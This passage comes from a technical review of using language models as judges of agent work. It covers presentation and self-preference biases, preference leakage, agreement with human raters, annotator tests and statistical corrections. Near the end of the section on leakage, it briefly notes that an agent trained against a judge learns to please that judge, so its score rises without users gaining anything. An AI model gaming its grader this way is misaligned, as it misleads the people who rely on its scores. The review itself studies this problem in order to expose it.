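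Chi and colleagues also had judges check 412 specific requirements in 222 versions of games, such as that the player can stand on a platform. Accuracy was 77.0% for a judge that could only inspect the code and 81.6% for one that could also play the game. It rose from 63.0% to 71.1% on broken requirements, but only from 91.0% to 92.1% on working ones. The 77.0% and 81.6% figures weight these two groups equally, although 323 requirements were broken and only 89 worked. Weighting every requirement equally would give about 69% and 76%.

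This test somewhat favours judges that play, because its list of broken requirements came from players' complaints, which a language model extracted and a person checked. The list therefore consists of faults that show up in play, and would not include a security flaw that only a reader of the code could find.

### Step by step, planned once or at random

A computer-use agent normally calls a model after each action to read the screen and choose the next action. Chi and colleagues tried two methods that need fewer model calls. In the first, a model receives the first screen and the code and plans the whole sequence of actions in a single call. In the second, a program picks visible buttons, links and text boxes at random, without any model. They trained a separate reward model on the records from each method and gave neither reward model the code.

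| Method | Model calls to explore one site | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | Up to about 30 | 70.1% |
| Planned once | 1 | 69.0% |
| Random | 0 | 68.0% |

Exploring both sites in each of 1,000 pairs would take up to 60,000 calls with step-by-step exploration, 2,000 with a single plan and none with random exploration. The single plan gains about half of the difference in accuracy between random and step-by-step exploration, with a thirtieth of the calls. Chi and colleagues give no prices, but they name cost as one of the biggest obstacles to the method. Each figure in the table comes from one selected reward model, so one-point gaps are tentative.

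For most websites, a single plan looks like the best value. Games are different because they have few buttons for a random program to find and because a plan can't react to what happens on screen. On games, step-by-step records gave 75.0% and random ones 70.8%.

An evaluator trained on good records can't safely grade from poorer ones. The reward model trained on step-by-step records fell from 70.1% to 67.3% when it judged from random ones. Poor exploration can be worse than none. Chi and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, WebDevJudge, in which a judge that operated the websites did worse than the best judges that didn't, because it made mistakes in planning and carrying out the tests.

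Even the best of these judges disagreed with about three votes in ten. Better exploration might resolve some of those disagreements, but others will stem from differences in taste between the judge and the voter, which more evidence about the websites cannot resolve.

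## Why automatic judges and people prefer different things

An automatic judge and a person may choose differently between the same two pieces of work because they weigh qualities differently, or because one of them responds more to presentation, such as length and layout. A language-model judge may also favour its own work or that of related models. If the weighting differs, someone has to decide which to use, whereas a judge that favours its own work only needs to be replaced.

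### What people reward in a data report

*DSArena*, published in November 2026, studied such disagreements on long agent tasks. A user uploads data, describes the analysis they want and picks one model, and the platform adds a second. Both agents have the same tools, and each delivers a report with its code, files and a log of the run. The user then votes blind between the two, labelled A and B in random order. In four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. Runs averaged 12 minutes and 28.5 tool calls, and PDF reports averaged 13 pages.

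Claude Opus 5 came first, winning 88.5% of its comparisons. Users gave reasons for 1,751 of the votes. The most common reasons were that the winning analysis was more complete (60.9%), was more accurate (48.5%) and had better charts (31.8%). Only 11.1% mentioned speed.

Stated reasons may not match what drives a vote, so the researchers also measured nine features of each analysis, including its running time, tool calls, words and figures. A strong model may happen to draw more figures without winning because of them. To allow for this, they added the features to a Bradley–Terry model:

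P(A wins) = σ(δ + η_A − η_B + α₁z₁ + … + α₉z₉)

Here η_A and η_B are the strengths of the two models, and δ allows for a preference for whichever analysis appears in position A. Each z is A's value minus B's for one feature, on a logarithmic scale and in standard deviations. Each feature has a fitted weight α. Its odds ratio, e^α, is the factor by which A's odds of winning change when its z increases by one standard deviation.

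The number of figures had the largest odds ratio (1.68), followed by running time (1.59) and the number of tables (1.58). If two models were equally strong, producing one standard deviation more figures than the other would raise a model's chance of winning from 50% to about 63%. The number of generated files had a smaller effect. Words, pages and tool calls had no clear effect after controlling for the other features.

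Controlling for the models' strengths greatly changes the estimated effect of some features. The run that used more tokens won only 49.7% of the time, but when the equation included the models' strengths and tokens as the only feature, the odds ratio for tokens was 1.56. Some weak models probably use a lot of tokens, which hides the benefit a given model gets from doing more work.

These are still correlations. An agent that explores the data thoroughly will draw more figures, and users may be rewarding the thoroughness. The votes also cover only finished runs, so they overstate people's patience. When users stopped one agent after the other had finished, 80.6% of those stops came within ten minutes.

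### The same reports in front of three judges

Three judges then voted on 500 of the pairs in the same blind format. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the user on 66.2% of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 67.2% and MiMo V2.6 Pro on 66.6%. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time. Each pair has only one user's vote, so nobody knows how often two users would have agreed.

The table shows how often people and judges chose the analysis with more of each feature, excluding pairs that tied on that feature. The judges' column averages the results for the three judges.

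| Chosen analysis | People, all votes | People, 500 pairs | Judges, same 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More figures | 57.2% | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| More pages | 50.4% | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| Faster run | 30.7% | 37.4% | 31.1% |
| More tool calls | 64.1% | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| More generated files | 67.2% | 64.9% | 71.7% |

On the 500 pairs, people chose the report with more figures 13.0 percentage points more often than the judges did, and the one with more pages 11.3 points more often. The gap for word count was only 2.9 points, so length alone does not explain these preferences. The judges leaned towards more tool calls and files, and in their written explanations they emphasized validation, consistent numbers and statistical support for the conclusions.

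The first two columns differ far more on page count than chance would normally produce. People chose the report with more pages about half the time across all votes, but 68.9% of the time in the 500 pairs, so those pairs are probably not typical of the whole. For figures, people's rate across all votes is almost the same as the judges' rate on the sample. The gaps between people and judges are real for these 500 pairs, but they might be much smaller, or even reversed, if the judges voted on all 2,038.

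Better evidence that users and judges have different priorities comes from 37 pairs in which the judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. Luna and MiMo each chose the more correct report in 29 of the 37, Sonnet chose it in 25, and the users chose it in only 15. One of these pairs involved a survival analysis, which estimates how long it takes until an event such as a death or a machine failure. The user preferred the report with stronger charts. All three judges preferred the other, and two of them credited it for properly handling cases in which the event had not yet happened and for not treating a non-significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

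This comparison is partly circular because the judges decided which report was more correct. Also, 15 out of 37 is consistent with users' choices being unrelated to correctness, so it does not show that people prefer wrong analyses.

### Whose preference to follow

There is a good case for siding with the users, who know what question they wanted answered and have to use the report. A figure can show a trend or an outlier that would be hard to spot in a paragraph of test statistics. Judges may also give credit for caveats and diagnostic checks that an agent adds to every report. If the evaluation is meant to predict which product people will choose, their choice is the correct answer by definition.

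Users evidently care about accuracy, since they cited it in almost half of the votes that included reasons. The case for the judges is that users often can't check accuracy, and they vote before acting on the result. If the analysis is wrong, the charts make the mistake more persuasive.

Votes seem to be a good measure of whether a report communicates well but a poor measure of whether its conclusions are true. An evaluator who needs both should have users vote on usefulness and a statistician check the conclusions. Having an expert grade the 37 conflicting pairs would cost little and would show how often the judges were right about correctness.

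Sometimes the human choice is hard to defend. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) evaluates web applications written by 17 models. An agent explores each application, using counters inserted into the code to find and return to parts it missed. Judges then score the application's looks, its ease of use and how well it meets the request, with equal weight on each. On 197 pairs with human votes, people preferred the higher-scoring application in 85.3%. Agreement was 73.8% on the 65 pairs with the closest scores, and there was only one disagreement on the 50 pairs with the widest gaps.

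That disagreement concerned two versions of Sudoku. The human voter chose the one with a polished page, which crashed when the player entered the game, over one that looked sparse but worked. Six annotators had reviewed all the votes and corrected bad ones, so this was probably not a careless click. The voter may have forgiven the crash, or may never have tried to play, in which case the disagreement came from missing evidence. The working game's higher automatic score also depends on how much weight the scoring gives to looks.

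The review of the votes probably explains part of the high agreement. The study by Chi and colleagues had no such review, and its judges, which used websites before voting, agreed with about 70% of Arena's votes.

### Order, length and formatting

Figures and validation checks are differences of substance between two analyses, but a judge's verdict can also change when only the presentation differs. To measure this, researchers write pairs of answers that differ in one respect, such as length, and see which one the judge prefers.

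Soumik did this with 375 pairs and the five judges from 2025 described earlier, scoring each bias so that zero means no preference. Order hardly mattered, with a bias of at most 0.04 for any judge. Formatting mattered much more, with biases from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of answers with headings, lists and other markup over the same material in plain prose. Order also affects people, as Arena found when voters favoured the model on the left.

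The preference for length depended on the judge. Llama 3.3 70B and the two Gemini models preferred longer answers, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). A fixed length penalty, which evaluators sometimes add to correct for verbosity, would therefore help with the Gemini judges but make Claude's verdicts worse. No judge went by length alone, and when one answer was complete and the other cut short, every judge picked the complete one at least 88% of the time.

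Length effects may also vary by task. Fronset's *Judge Length Bias Flips Direction Between Similar Tasks* reports data from the company's own benchmark of 22 content tasks. The answers its judges picked were shorter on average than the rejected ones in 17 tasks and longer in five. Picked answers averaged 627 tokens against 1,368 for rejected ones in newsletter copy, but 3,333 against 2,203 in summaries. The judges favoured longer answers for short promotional posts but shorter ones for promotional messages on X, a similar task.

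These figures are weaker evidence than Soumik's, because the answers differed in more than length. If the best newsletter writer is a concise model, its answers will be both shorter and more successful. The *DSArena* votes on token use show how misleading such a raw comparison can be. The token counts may also include reasoning that the judges never saw, since a message on X doesn't need 2,471 tokens.

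Lists of known biases have a further weakness, which is that researchers only find the biases they think to test. Researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University tried to discover them from human votes instead. Their method, in *Auditing the Judge* (2026), has three steps:

1. Collect cases in which the judge disagrees with people, and look for features that the judge's choices have in common.
2. Take cases in which the judge agrees with people, rewrite an answer to change one of those features, and count how often the verdict reverses.
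3. Fit a regression to these effects and subtract the estimated bias from future verdicts, without retraining the judge.

EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) reports that the first step of the study used 1,830 cases from five public datasets in which people were unanimous and the judge disagreed with them. Rewriting answers as comprehensive lists had the strongest effect, reversing 28.6% of verdicts on average and 39.4% of GPT-4o's. A focus on implementation reversed 19.6% on average, a professional tone 15.4%, technical jargon 8.3% and a narrative structure 7.9%. The researchers' regression corrected about 31.8% of the shifts they attributed to bias.

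Changing the length of an answer reversed GPT-4o's verdict in 36.6% of tests, although Soumik found the same model nearly neutral about length. Both results can be true, because a judge that favors the longer answer on some questions and the shorter one on others can have an average preference near zero even if length decides many of its verdicts. An average near zero is therefore weak evidence that length doesn't affect a judge's verdicts.

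A judge's reversal after a rewrite can be reasonable. Turning a set of instructions into a list can make them easier to follow, and people might change their votes too. A reversal is a bias relative to people only if people shown the same rewrite would not make it. A judge's verdicts also vary a little when nothing changes, so that rate of reversal needs subtracting as well.

Reward models are no less prone to bias than prompted judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested both on 12 kinds of bias, including length, appeals to authority and emotional tone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong reward model, were both highly susceptible to several of them. This is unsurprising for reward models, since they learn from people's votes, and presentation influences people too.

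### Favour for a model's own answers

Arena (2026) reported in September that language-model judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose them. The increase is relative, so if people choose a model's responses in 40% of comparisons, the same model as judge would choose them in 68%. The increase has to be smaller for models whose responses people choose often. A model that wins 70% of human votes could exceed that rate by at most 43%, even if it always chose its own responses.

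Using human votes as the baseline addresses the objection that a strong model should prefer its own answers when they are better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Beyond the Surface* against studies that only compare the scores a judge gives its own answers with the scores it gives other models' answers. They use separate "gold" judgements to represent each answer's actual quality.

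Human votes can't show why a judge chose its own answer. A model that learned to value validation checks will put them in its own reports and reward them in anyone else's. It would then seem to favour itself even if it couldn't recognize its own work. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) point out that ratings can also make a judge seem to favour itself. If a judge gives every answer an 8 where people would give a 6, its ratings of its own answers will look inflated, although it is equally generous to its competitors. After allowing for quality and for such differences in scale, they still found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own outputs, and those of related models, too highly.

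In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested self-preference on mathematics, code and knowledge questions, which give a cleaner test because their answers can be checked. Strong models mostly preferred their own answers when those answers were better. But when a strong model was wrong, it was more likely than a weak one to choose its own answer.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate these two situations. Let a be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is truly better. The judge votes for itself with probability g when its answer is better and h when it is worse. Its bias is the rate at which it votes for itself, minus the rate at which it deserves to win:

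bias = (1 − a) × h − a × (1 − g)

Suppose that a judge's own answer is better 70% of the time, and that the judge picks its own answer in 90% of those cases and in 40% of the others. It then wrongly picks its own answer in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of all cases and wrongly rejects it in 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%. The bias is the difference between the two, or five percentage points. Earlier studies focused on h, the 40%, as the harmful part.

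Roytburg and colleagues argue that even h overstates the problem. If a judge could not solve a question, it may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote them. They therefore added a control:

1. Find the questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer.
2. Measure how often the judge votes for its own answer over the reference.
3. Replace its answer with one from another model that was also worse than the reference, and measure how often the judge votes for that.
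4. Subtract the second rate from the first.

In the example, if the judge picks other models' inferior answers 35% of the time, only five of the 40 points depend on whose answer it was.

They applied the control to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. Only 51% of the earlier results remained statistically significant, and on average the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Llama 3.2 3B chose its own wrong answers to mathematics problems 30.6% of the time, but other models' wrong answers about 36% of the time. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo also chose inferior news summaries by other models more often than inferior summaries of their own.

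The control does not remove the effect entirely. More results remained significant than the roughly 5% expected by chance if no judge favoured itself. On a set of only 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5 72B voted for its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time and for other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time. Larger models still tended to show more self-preference than smaller ones. The control also changed which judges looked worst. On the coding tasks, the same Qwen model went from one of the lowest measured rates to the highest.

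One objection is that two wrong answers may not be equally wrong, and the judge's own may have been more convincing. Roytburg and colleagues got similar, though less precise, results when they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The objection is stronger for open-ended tasks such as summaries, where other language models decided which answer was worse.

Asking the judge to reason before voting costs little, but the evidence that it reduces self-preference is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that it helped some judges, but Qwen judges tended to favour their own outputs more.

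These experiments used short answers and models that are now old. *WebCraftBench* provides a small check on newer models and longer work, because its main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was also one of the models it ranked. Liu and colleagues repeated the scoring with Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 130 of the 136 pairs of models stayed in the same order. Opus 4.8 fell only from sixth place to seventh. Its successor, Claude Opus 5, was first under both judges and had a larger lead under Gemini. These results show little sign of favouritism towards the Claude family. However, Gemini graded from records that Opus 4.8 made while exploring the applications, so any favouritism at that stage would have affected both rankings.

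Bias towards models from the judge's own family is also unlikely to explain most of the disagreement in *DSArena*. Luna was one of the 12 contestants, and the other two judges were closely related to some of them. But the three judges come from different companies, so this bias would have led them to favour different contestants. Instead, they agreed with users at almost the same rate, and all three chose the report they judged more correct far more often than users did.

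### Judges and the models trained on their output

A judge may also favour a model from another company if that model learned from the judge's output. Developers often use a strong model to write training examples for a weaker one, or to choose which of the weaker model's answers to reinforce. The weaker model learns some useful skills this way, but it also picks up the strong model's habits, such as its phrasing, its report layout and the checks it tends to mention. If the strong model later serves as the judge, it may reward those habits. Evaluation researchers call this preference leakage, and it resembles the leakage of test questions into training data.

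Hiding the models' names or keeping the judge out of the competition does not help, because the resemblance is in the work itself. The control used by Roytburg and colleagues could even conceal the problem, because it treats any other model as unrelated to the judge. If a replacement answer came from a model in the judge's own family, or from one trained on the judge's output, the judge's bias toward that answer would raise the baseline. Subtracting that baseline would then make self-preference look smaller than it is.

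A better test of whether judges favor models trained on their own writing uses two candidate judges, J and K, and two copies of the same base model. Developers train one copy on examples written by J and the other on examples written by K, and both judges then compare the copies' answers on the same tasks. If the J-trained copy has a win rate of 60% under J but 45% under K, the 15-point gap can't be due to the quality of the answers, since both judges saw the same ones. Both judges may differ from people, and human votes on the same pairs would show by how much.

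Judges don't always strongly favour text from models that share their family or training style. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models with different trained characters score the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly.

Leakage is harder to rule out than self-preference because it depends on how developers trained each model, and they rarely publish all the details. An evaluator can at least avoid grading an agent with the same judge used to train it. An agent trained against a judge learns whatever that judge rewards, including long lists and a professional tone, so its score will rise even if users see no improvement. A judge from an unrelated developer reduces this risk, but if all the leading judges reward the same things, only human votes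 will reveal it.

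## Testing a judge against people who disagree with each other

Human labels can expose a judge's biases, but people also disagree with each other. A judge that matches people on 80% of runs is poor if they agree with each other on 95%, but may be as good as another person if they agree on only 80%. To decide whether a judge is good enough, an evaluator therefore also has to measure how often people agree with each other.

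### High agreement without catching failures

If people pass 90 of 100 runs and a judge passes all 100, raw agreement is 90% but kappa is zero. Suppose a second judge catches 7 of the 10 failures and wrongly fails 5 of the 90 good runs. It agrees with people on 92 runs, only two more than the first judge, but its kappa is 0.59.

This happens with real judges. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested language models as checkers for BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is supposed to be grammatical and the other ungrammatical. People did not support the official answer for 5.5% of the pairs. A panel of three language models agreed with the human majority on 94.9% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people (93.4%). But the models found only 11% of the faulty pairs, while the five people found 44%. The models almost always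 chose the official answer, which was usually right.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found that raw agreement overstated the quality of all 21 judges they tested. On MT-Bench, kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement.

One remedy is to choose a more even mix of items. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a judge checked facts in meeting summaries and marked about 79% of them as supported by the transcript. Someone who marked every fact as supported would have agreed with the judge about 79% of the time. The researchers aimed for a sample with equal numbers of facts with each verdict, which lowers that figure to about 50%. Because the judge's normal work has a different mix, raw agreement on this sample doesn't predict raw agreement in use.

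Some researchers think kappa is too low when most verdicts are the same. If two people each fail 5 of 100 runs but have only one failure in common, they agree on 92% of runs and their kappa is 0.16. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) uses Gwet's AC1 for this reason. AC1 replaces kappa's chance-agreement term with 2q(1 − q), where q is the two raters' average pass rate, and is 0.91 for these two people.

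However, AC1 also gives 0.89 to the judge that passed every run. Kappa's low score for the two people is arguably fair, since they agreed on only one of the nine runs that at least one of them failed. It is safer to report the share of failures the judge caught and the share of good runs it passed, alongside whichever coefficient the evaluator prefers.

### The human ceiling

The usual standard for a judge is the human ceiling, which is how often people agree with each other on the same items. For example, OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests models on professional tasks, and experts from each occupation compare the results without knowing who produced them. A comparison took them over an hour on average, so OpenAI also trained an automated grader. The grader agreed with experts on 66% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 71%.

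OpenAI has since graded outside submissions with an automated grader based on GPT-5. Documentation from UK Government BEIS describes one such submission, on which GPT-5 scored 47.3%, plus or minus 6.2 points. The anonymous notes *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling* report that the grader agrees less with experts on work by strong OpenAI models. If so, the 66% average may overstate how well it grades that work.

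The gap of five points is small partly because the experts' own errors lower both figures. If every comparison had a correct answer and experts made independent mistakes, two experts who were each right 82.4% of the time would agree on 0.824² + 0.176² = 71% of comparisons. A grader that agreed with one of them 66% of the time would be right about 75% of the time, compared with 82.4% for an expert. A perfect grader would agree with a single expert 82% of the time, well above the 71% "ceiling". Many real comparisons have no correct answer, so these figures are only illustrative, but agreement between experts is clearly not an upper limit on how often a grader can agree with an expert.

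Dividing a judge's rate of agreement with people by people's rate of agreement with each other can also make the judge look better than it is. *MKA* (2026) used GDPval's measure on a judge that grades agents' professional work one criterion at a time. The judge agreed with people on 96.2% of verdicts and people agreed with each other on 99.8%, so the judge's rate was 96.4% of the human rate. But the judge disagreed with people about 19 times as often as they disagreed with each other.

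The judge's agreement with people must be measured the same way as people's agreement with each other. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people graded 168 images, and the average kappa between two of them was 0.53. The judge's kappa was 0.53 to 0.58 with each person but 0.73 with their majority verdict, which is easier to match because individual mistakes partly cancel out. Comparing 0.73 with 0.53 would make the judge look far better than a person, when it agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), the judge's kappa with each of three annotators was 0.57 to 0.61, slightly below the 0.64 to 0.68 between annotators.

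To compare a judge fairly with human raters when the target is a pooled label, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) holds out each rater in turn and scores that person against the others, just as it scores the judge. When evaluators study contested items separately, the people who identify those items should not also supply the human baseline, because their disagreement on them is built in. The study therefore uses one group of three raters to sort the items and another to measure agreement, which takes at least six raters per item.

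No single threshold for a judge's agreement with people works for every task. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the text labelling from 14 studies and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. In the seven studies where people agreed more, their average agreement with each other was 0.61, and all the models except the oldest had between 0.47 and 0.64 agreement with them. In the other seven, people's average agreement with each other was 0.28, and the same models had between 0.29 and 0.44 agreement with them. A judge with an alpha of 0.44 would be below the human average in the first group and above it in the second.

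### The alternative annotator test

A human ceiling gives an evaluator two numbers to compare but no rule for deciding. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison into a statistical test. At least three people first label the same 50 to 100 items. The test then works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator, A.
2. On each item, check whether A's label or the judge's is closer to the labels of the remaining annotators. If they are equally close, both get credit.
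3. Calculate the judge's advantage rate, which is the share of items on which it got credit, and do the same for A.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the judge's rate is higher than A's rate minus a margin ε. The margin allows for the fact that a judge is cheaper than a person.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct the results for multiple tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

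Every extra annotator gives an inadequate judge another chance to win by luck, so the test applies a correction, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins. The procedure remains valid even though the individual tests are related, since they share the same judge and many of the same people.

With three annotators and pass or fail verdicts, a run separates the judge from A only if the judge and A disagree and the other two annotators agree. Suppose this happens on 24 of 100 runs, and the other two side with the judge on 10 and with A on 14. The remaining 76 runs are ties, which count for both, so the advantage rates are 86% for the judge and 90% for A. With a margin of 15 points, the data must show that the judge's true rate is no more than 15 points below A's. The p-value is about 0.014, and if the comparisons with the other two annotators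 give similar results, the judge passes even after the correction. With 50 runs and the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.06 and the judge would fail.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four prompting techniques on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and technique passed. This count is generous because they tried many combinations on each dataset, and a judge chosen in advance would pass less often.

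*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) used the test on a judge that checked web pages for 15 features. Three members of the research team labelled 50 pages, and the judge passed the test for all 15 features, with an average advantage rate of 97%.

### What a pass does and doesn't justify

Passing the test justifies using the judge in place of one more annotator from the same pool, on the same kind of item and with the same instructions. It doesn't show that the judge's verdicts are correct, since the annotators may all have missed the same error. It also doesn't justify using the judge on a new type of agent whose failures look different. The test is easier to pass when the annotators are careless. RideWay couldn't have used it to audit its judges, because only one person relabelled each run.

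A judge that labels every run a success can also pass this test. Suppose 90 of 100 runs are good, and three annotators each mislabel one run in ten at random. When annotator A wrongly fails a good run, the other two usually agree with the judge. When A correctly fails a bad run, they usually agree with A. Each of these outcomes occurs on about seven runs, so the judge appears to be as good as A and easily clears a margin of 15 points, although it detects none of the failures. Calderon and colleagues propose a variant for unbalanced labels, and anyone evaluating agents that mostly succeed should use it or a more balanced sample.

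A judge can also agree with humans almost as often as they agree with each other and still be biased. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), 40% of the judge's scores were within ten percentage points of a human grader's score, compared with 46.7% for pairs of human graders. But the judge was 6.4 points more lenient on average, and an evaluator would still have to correct for this before reporting its scores.

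### When a rater would accept either verdict

A label may also fail to show what the rater thinks. If a customer asks for "a morning flight" and the agent books one at 11:40, a rater might find both a pass and a fail reasonable, but the rating form allows only one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy and argues that it can lead evaluators to choose the wrong judge.

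In the following invented example, the people who would accept either verdict choose "pass" half the time. Judge 1 always chooses "fail" when it would accept either verdict. The judges' percentages come from grading the same run repeatedly.

| Rater | Accepts only "pass" | Accepts only "fail" | Accepts either | Chooses "pass" when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 30% | 55% |
| Judge 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
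| Judge 2 | 55% | 45% | 0% | 55% |

Judge 1 evaluates the run exactly as people do and differs only in how it breaks ties. Because of that difference, its forced choices disagree with the majority of people, while Judge 2's match people's perfectly.

Guerdan and colleagues propose asking each rater for a response set, which contains every verdict the rater considers reasonable. The evaluator then calculates the share of raters who included each verdict. These shares are 70% for "pass" and 60% for "fail" for both people and Judge 1, and 55% and 45% for Judge 2. A judge's error is the average squared difference between its shares and the human shares. It is zero for Judge 1 and (0.15² + 0.15²) / 2 = 0.0225 for Judge 2, so the ranking reverses.

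An evaluator can't recover the response sets from forced choices alone. The 55% for people in the table could come from the views in the first row or those in the third. Guerdan and colleagues prove that an evaluator can recover the response sets only if raters have instructions for what to do when several answers seem reasonable, such as choosing an added "maybe" option.

They compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 30% worse than judges chosen by response sets. The largest reversal was on the task of deciding whether online comments were toxic. Forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small second to last, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were.

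The toxicity dataset contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume what share of the people who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The result depends on that share. In a version of the test with five judges, Sonnet's decisions matched people's most often when the share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small's did when it was 30% or more. The squared-difference measure ranked Mistral Small first even when the share was zero, although Mistral Small's decisions then matched people's on only 6% of comments, compared with 61% for Sonnet. If the evaluator knows what decision the judge will be used for, it is safer to test the judge on that decision directly.

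The case for clearer instructions is easier to accept, although it comes from simulations. In them, one rating per item with a rule for unclear cases worked as well for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without a rule.

### When few runs have more than one label

Every method for comparing a judge with people needs several people to label the same items, but teams on a tight budget usually spread their labels over as many runs as possible. If people label 1,000 runs and only 5% get a second label, the human ceiling depends on 50 runs. If the two people agree on 40 of those, the ceiling is 80%, with a margin of error of 11 points. A judge that agrees with people on 74% of the runs could then be worse than a person or just as good.

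*Auto-Features* (2026), a dataset about car features, has slightly more overlap. Two people labelled 108 of its 1,301 tasks, or about 8%. Kappa was 0.641 between people on those 108 tasks and 0.682 between people and a language model on all 1,301. If the shared tasks were harder, the model would look better than it is. The researchers claim only that the model is as reliable as one more annotator. Comparing the model with people on the same 108 tasks would remove the mismatch, but the result would still be uncertain with so few tasks.

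A related problem is that different people label different items. The alternative annotator test can't handle this, because it needs the same annotators throughout. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, dropped this requirement, which 11 of their 20 datasets did not meet. Their test repeats the following steps many times:

1. Draw a new sample of items from the dataset, allowing repeats.
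2. For each item, draw three of its human labels at random.
3. Make a copy of this panel and replace one of its labels, chosen at random, with the judge's.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panels and for the mixed ones.

The judge passes if agreement drops by no more than a set margin in at least 95% of the repetitions. By default, the margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − alpha). If the human alpha is 0.5, the margin is 0.05, so alpha can drop to 0.45.

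Because alpha corrects for chance, this test rejects the judge that passed everything in the earlier example. The three annotators in that example would have an alpha of about 0.39, so the mixed panel would need an alpha above 0.33. Replacing one annotator with that judge lowers alpha to about 0.15.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges. With the default prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. With the best of five prompting techniques for each combination, they passed in 95, or 47%, though some of that gain may be due to chance, since the best of five results was chosen each time. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task. A judge can pass while ignoring the views of a minority, so Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group if those views matter. They advise against using the test when human alpha is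 below 0.2, because there is then too little shared opinion for a judge to preserve.

The test still needs at least three human labels on every item it uses, so it can't use runs that have only one. But around 100 items are often enough. A team could choose about 100 runs at random, have three people label each of them, and give the rest a single label or none. For customer-service trajectories, which take 20 minutes per label, labeling those 100 runs would take 100 hours in total.

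## Correcting automatic scores with a small set of human labels

An evaluator can use the human labels collected to test a judge to correct the judge's average score over many other runs. Statisticians have two main ways to do this. Prediction-powered inference measures the judge's average error on the labeled runs and subtracts it from the judge's average score on the others. The misclassification correction uses the labels to estimate how often the judge passes good runs and how often it passes bad ones, then calculates the success rate that would produce the judge's overall pass rate.

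In one example, a judge grades 1,000 runs by an agent and passes 70% of them. The evaluator draws another 100 runs at random from the same agent and the same mix of tasks, and both people and the judge grade these runs.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| People fail | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The estimated success rate from the labels alone is 60%. Its standard error, the typical size of the random error, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, from 50% to 70%. The judge's estimate of 70% has a standard error of only 0.014, but on the labelled runs the judge overestimated the success rate by 12 points.

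### Subtracting the judge's average error

Let Y be the human verdict on a run and f the judge's, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. There are n labelled runs and N runs that only the judge has graded. Prediction-powered inference estimates the success rate as

θ̂ = (mean of f over the N runs) + (mean of Y − f over the n labelled runs)

In the example, the estimate is 0.70 + (0.60 − 0.72) = 0.58. The estimate is right on average no matter how bad the judge is, because the judge's average cancels (E[f] + E[Y] − E[f] = E[Y]). This holds as long as both sets are random samples of the same kind of runs.

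The two sets have no runs in common, so their random errors are independent and the variances add up:

Var(θ̂) = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

A judge that passes 70% of runs has Var(f) = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The difference Y − f is +1 on three labelled runs, −1 on 15 and 0 on the other 82. Its mean is −0.12 and its mean square is 0.18, so its variance is 0.18 − 0.12² = 0.1656. The variance of the corrected estimate is 0.00021 + 0.00166 = 0.00187, so its standard error is about 0.043, compared with 0.049 for the labels alone.

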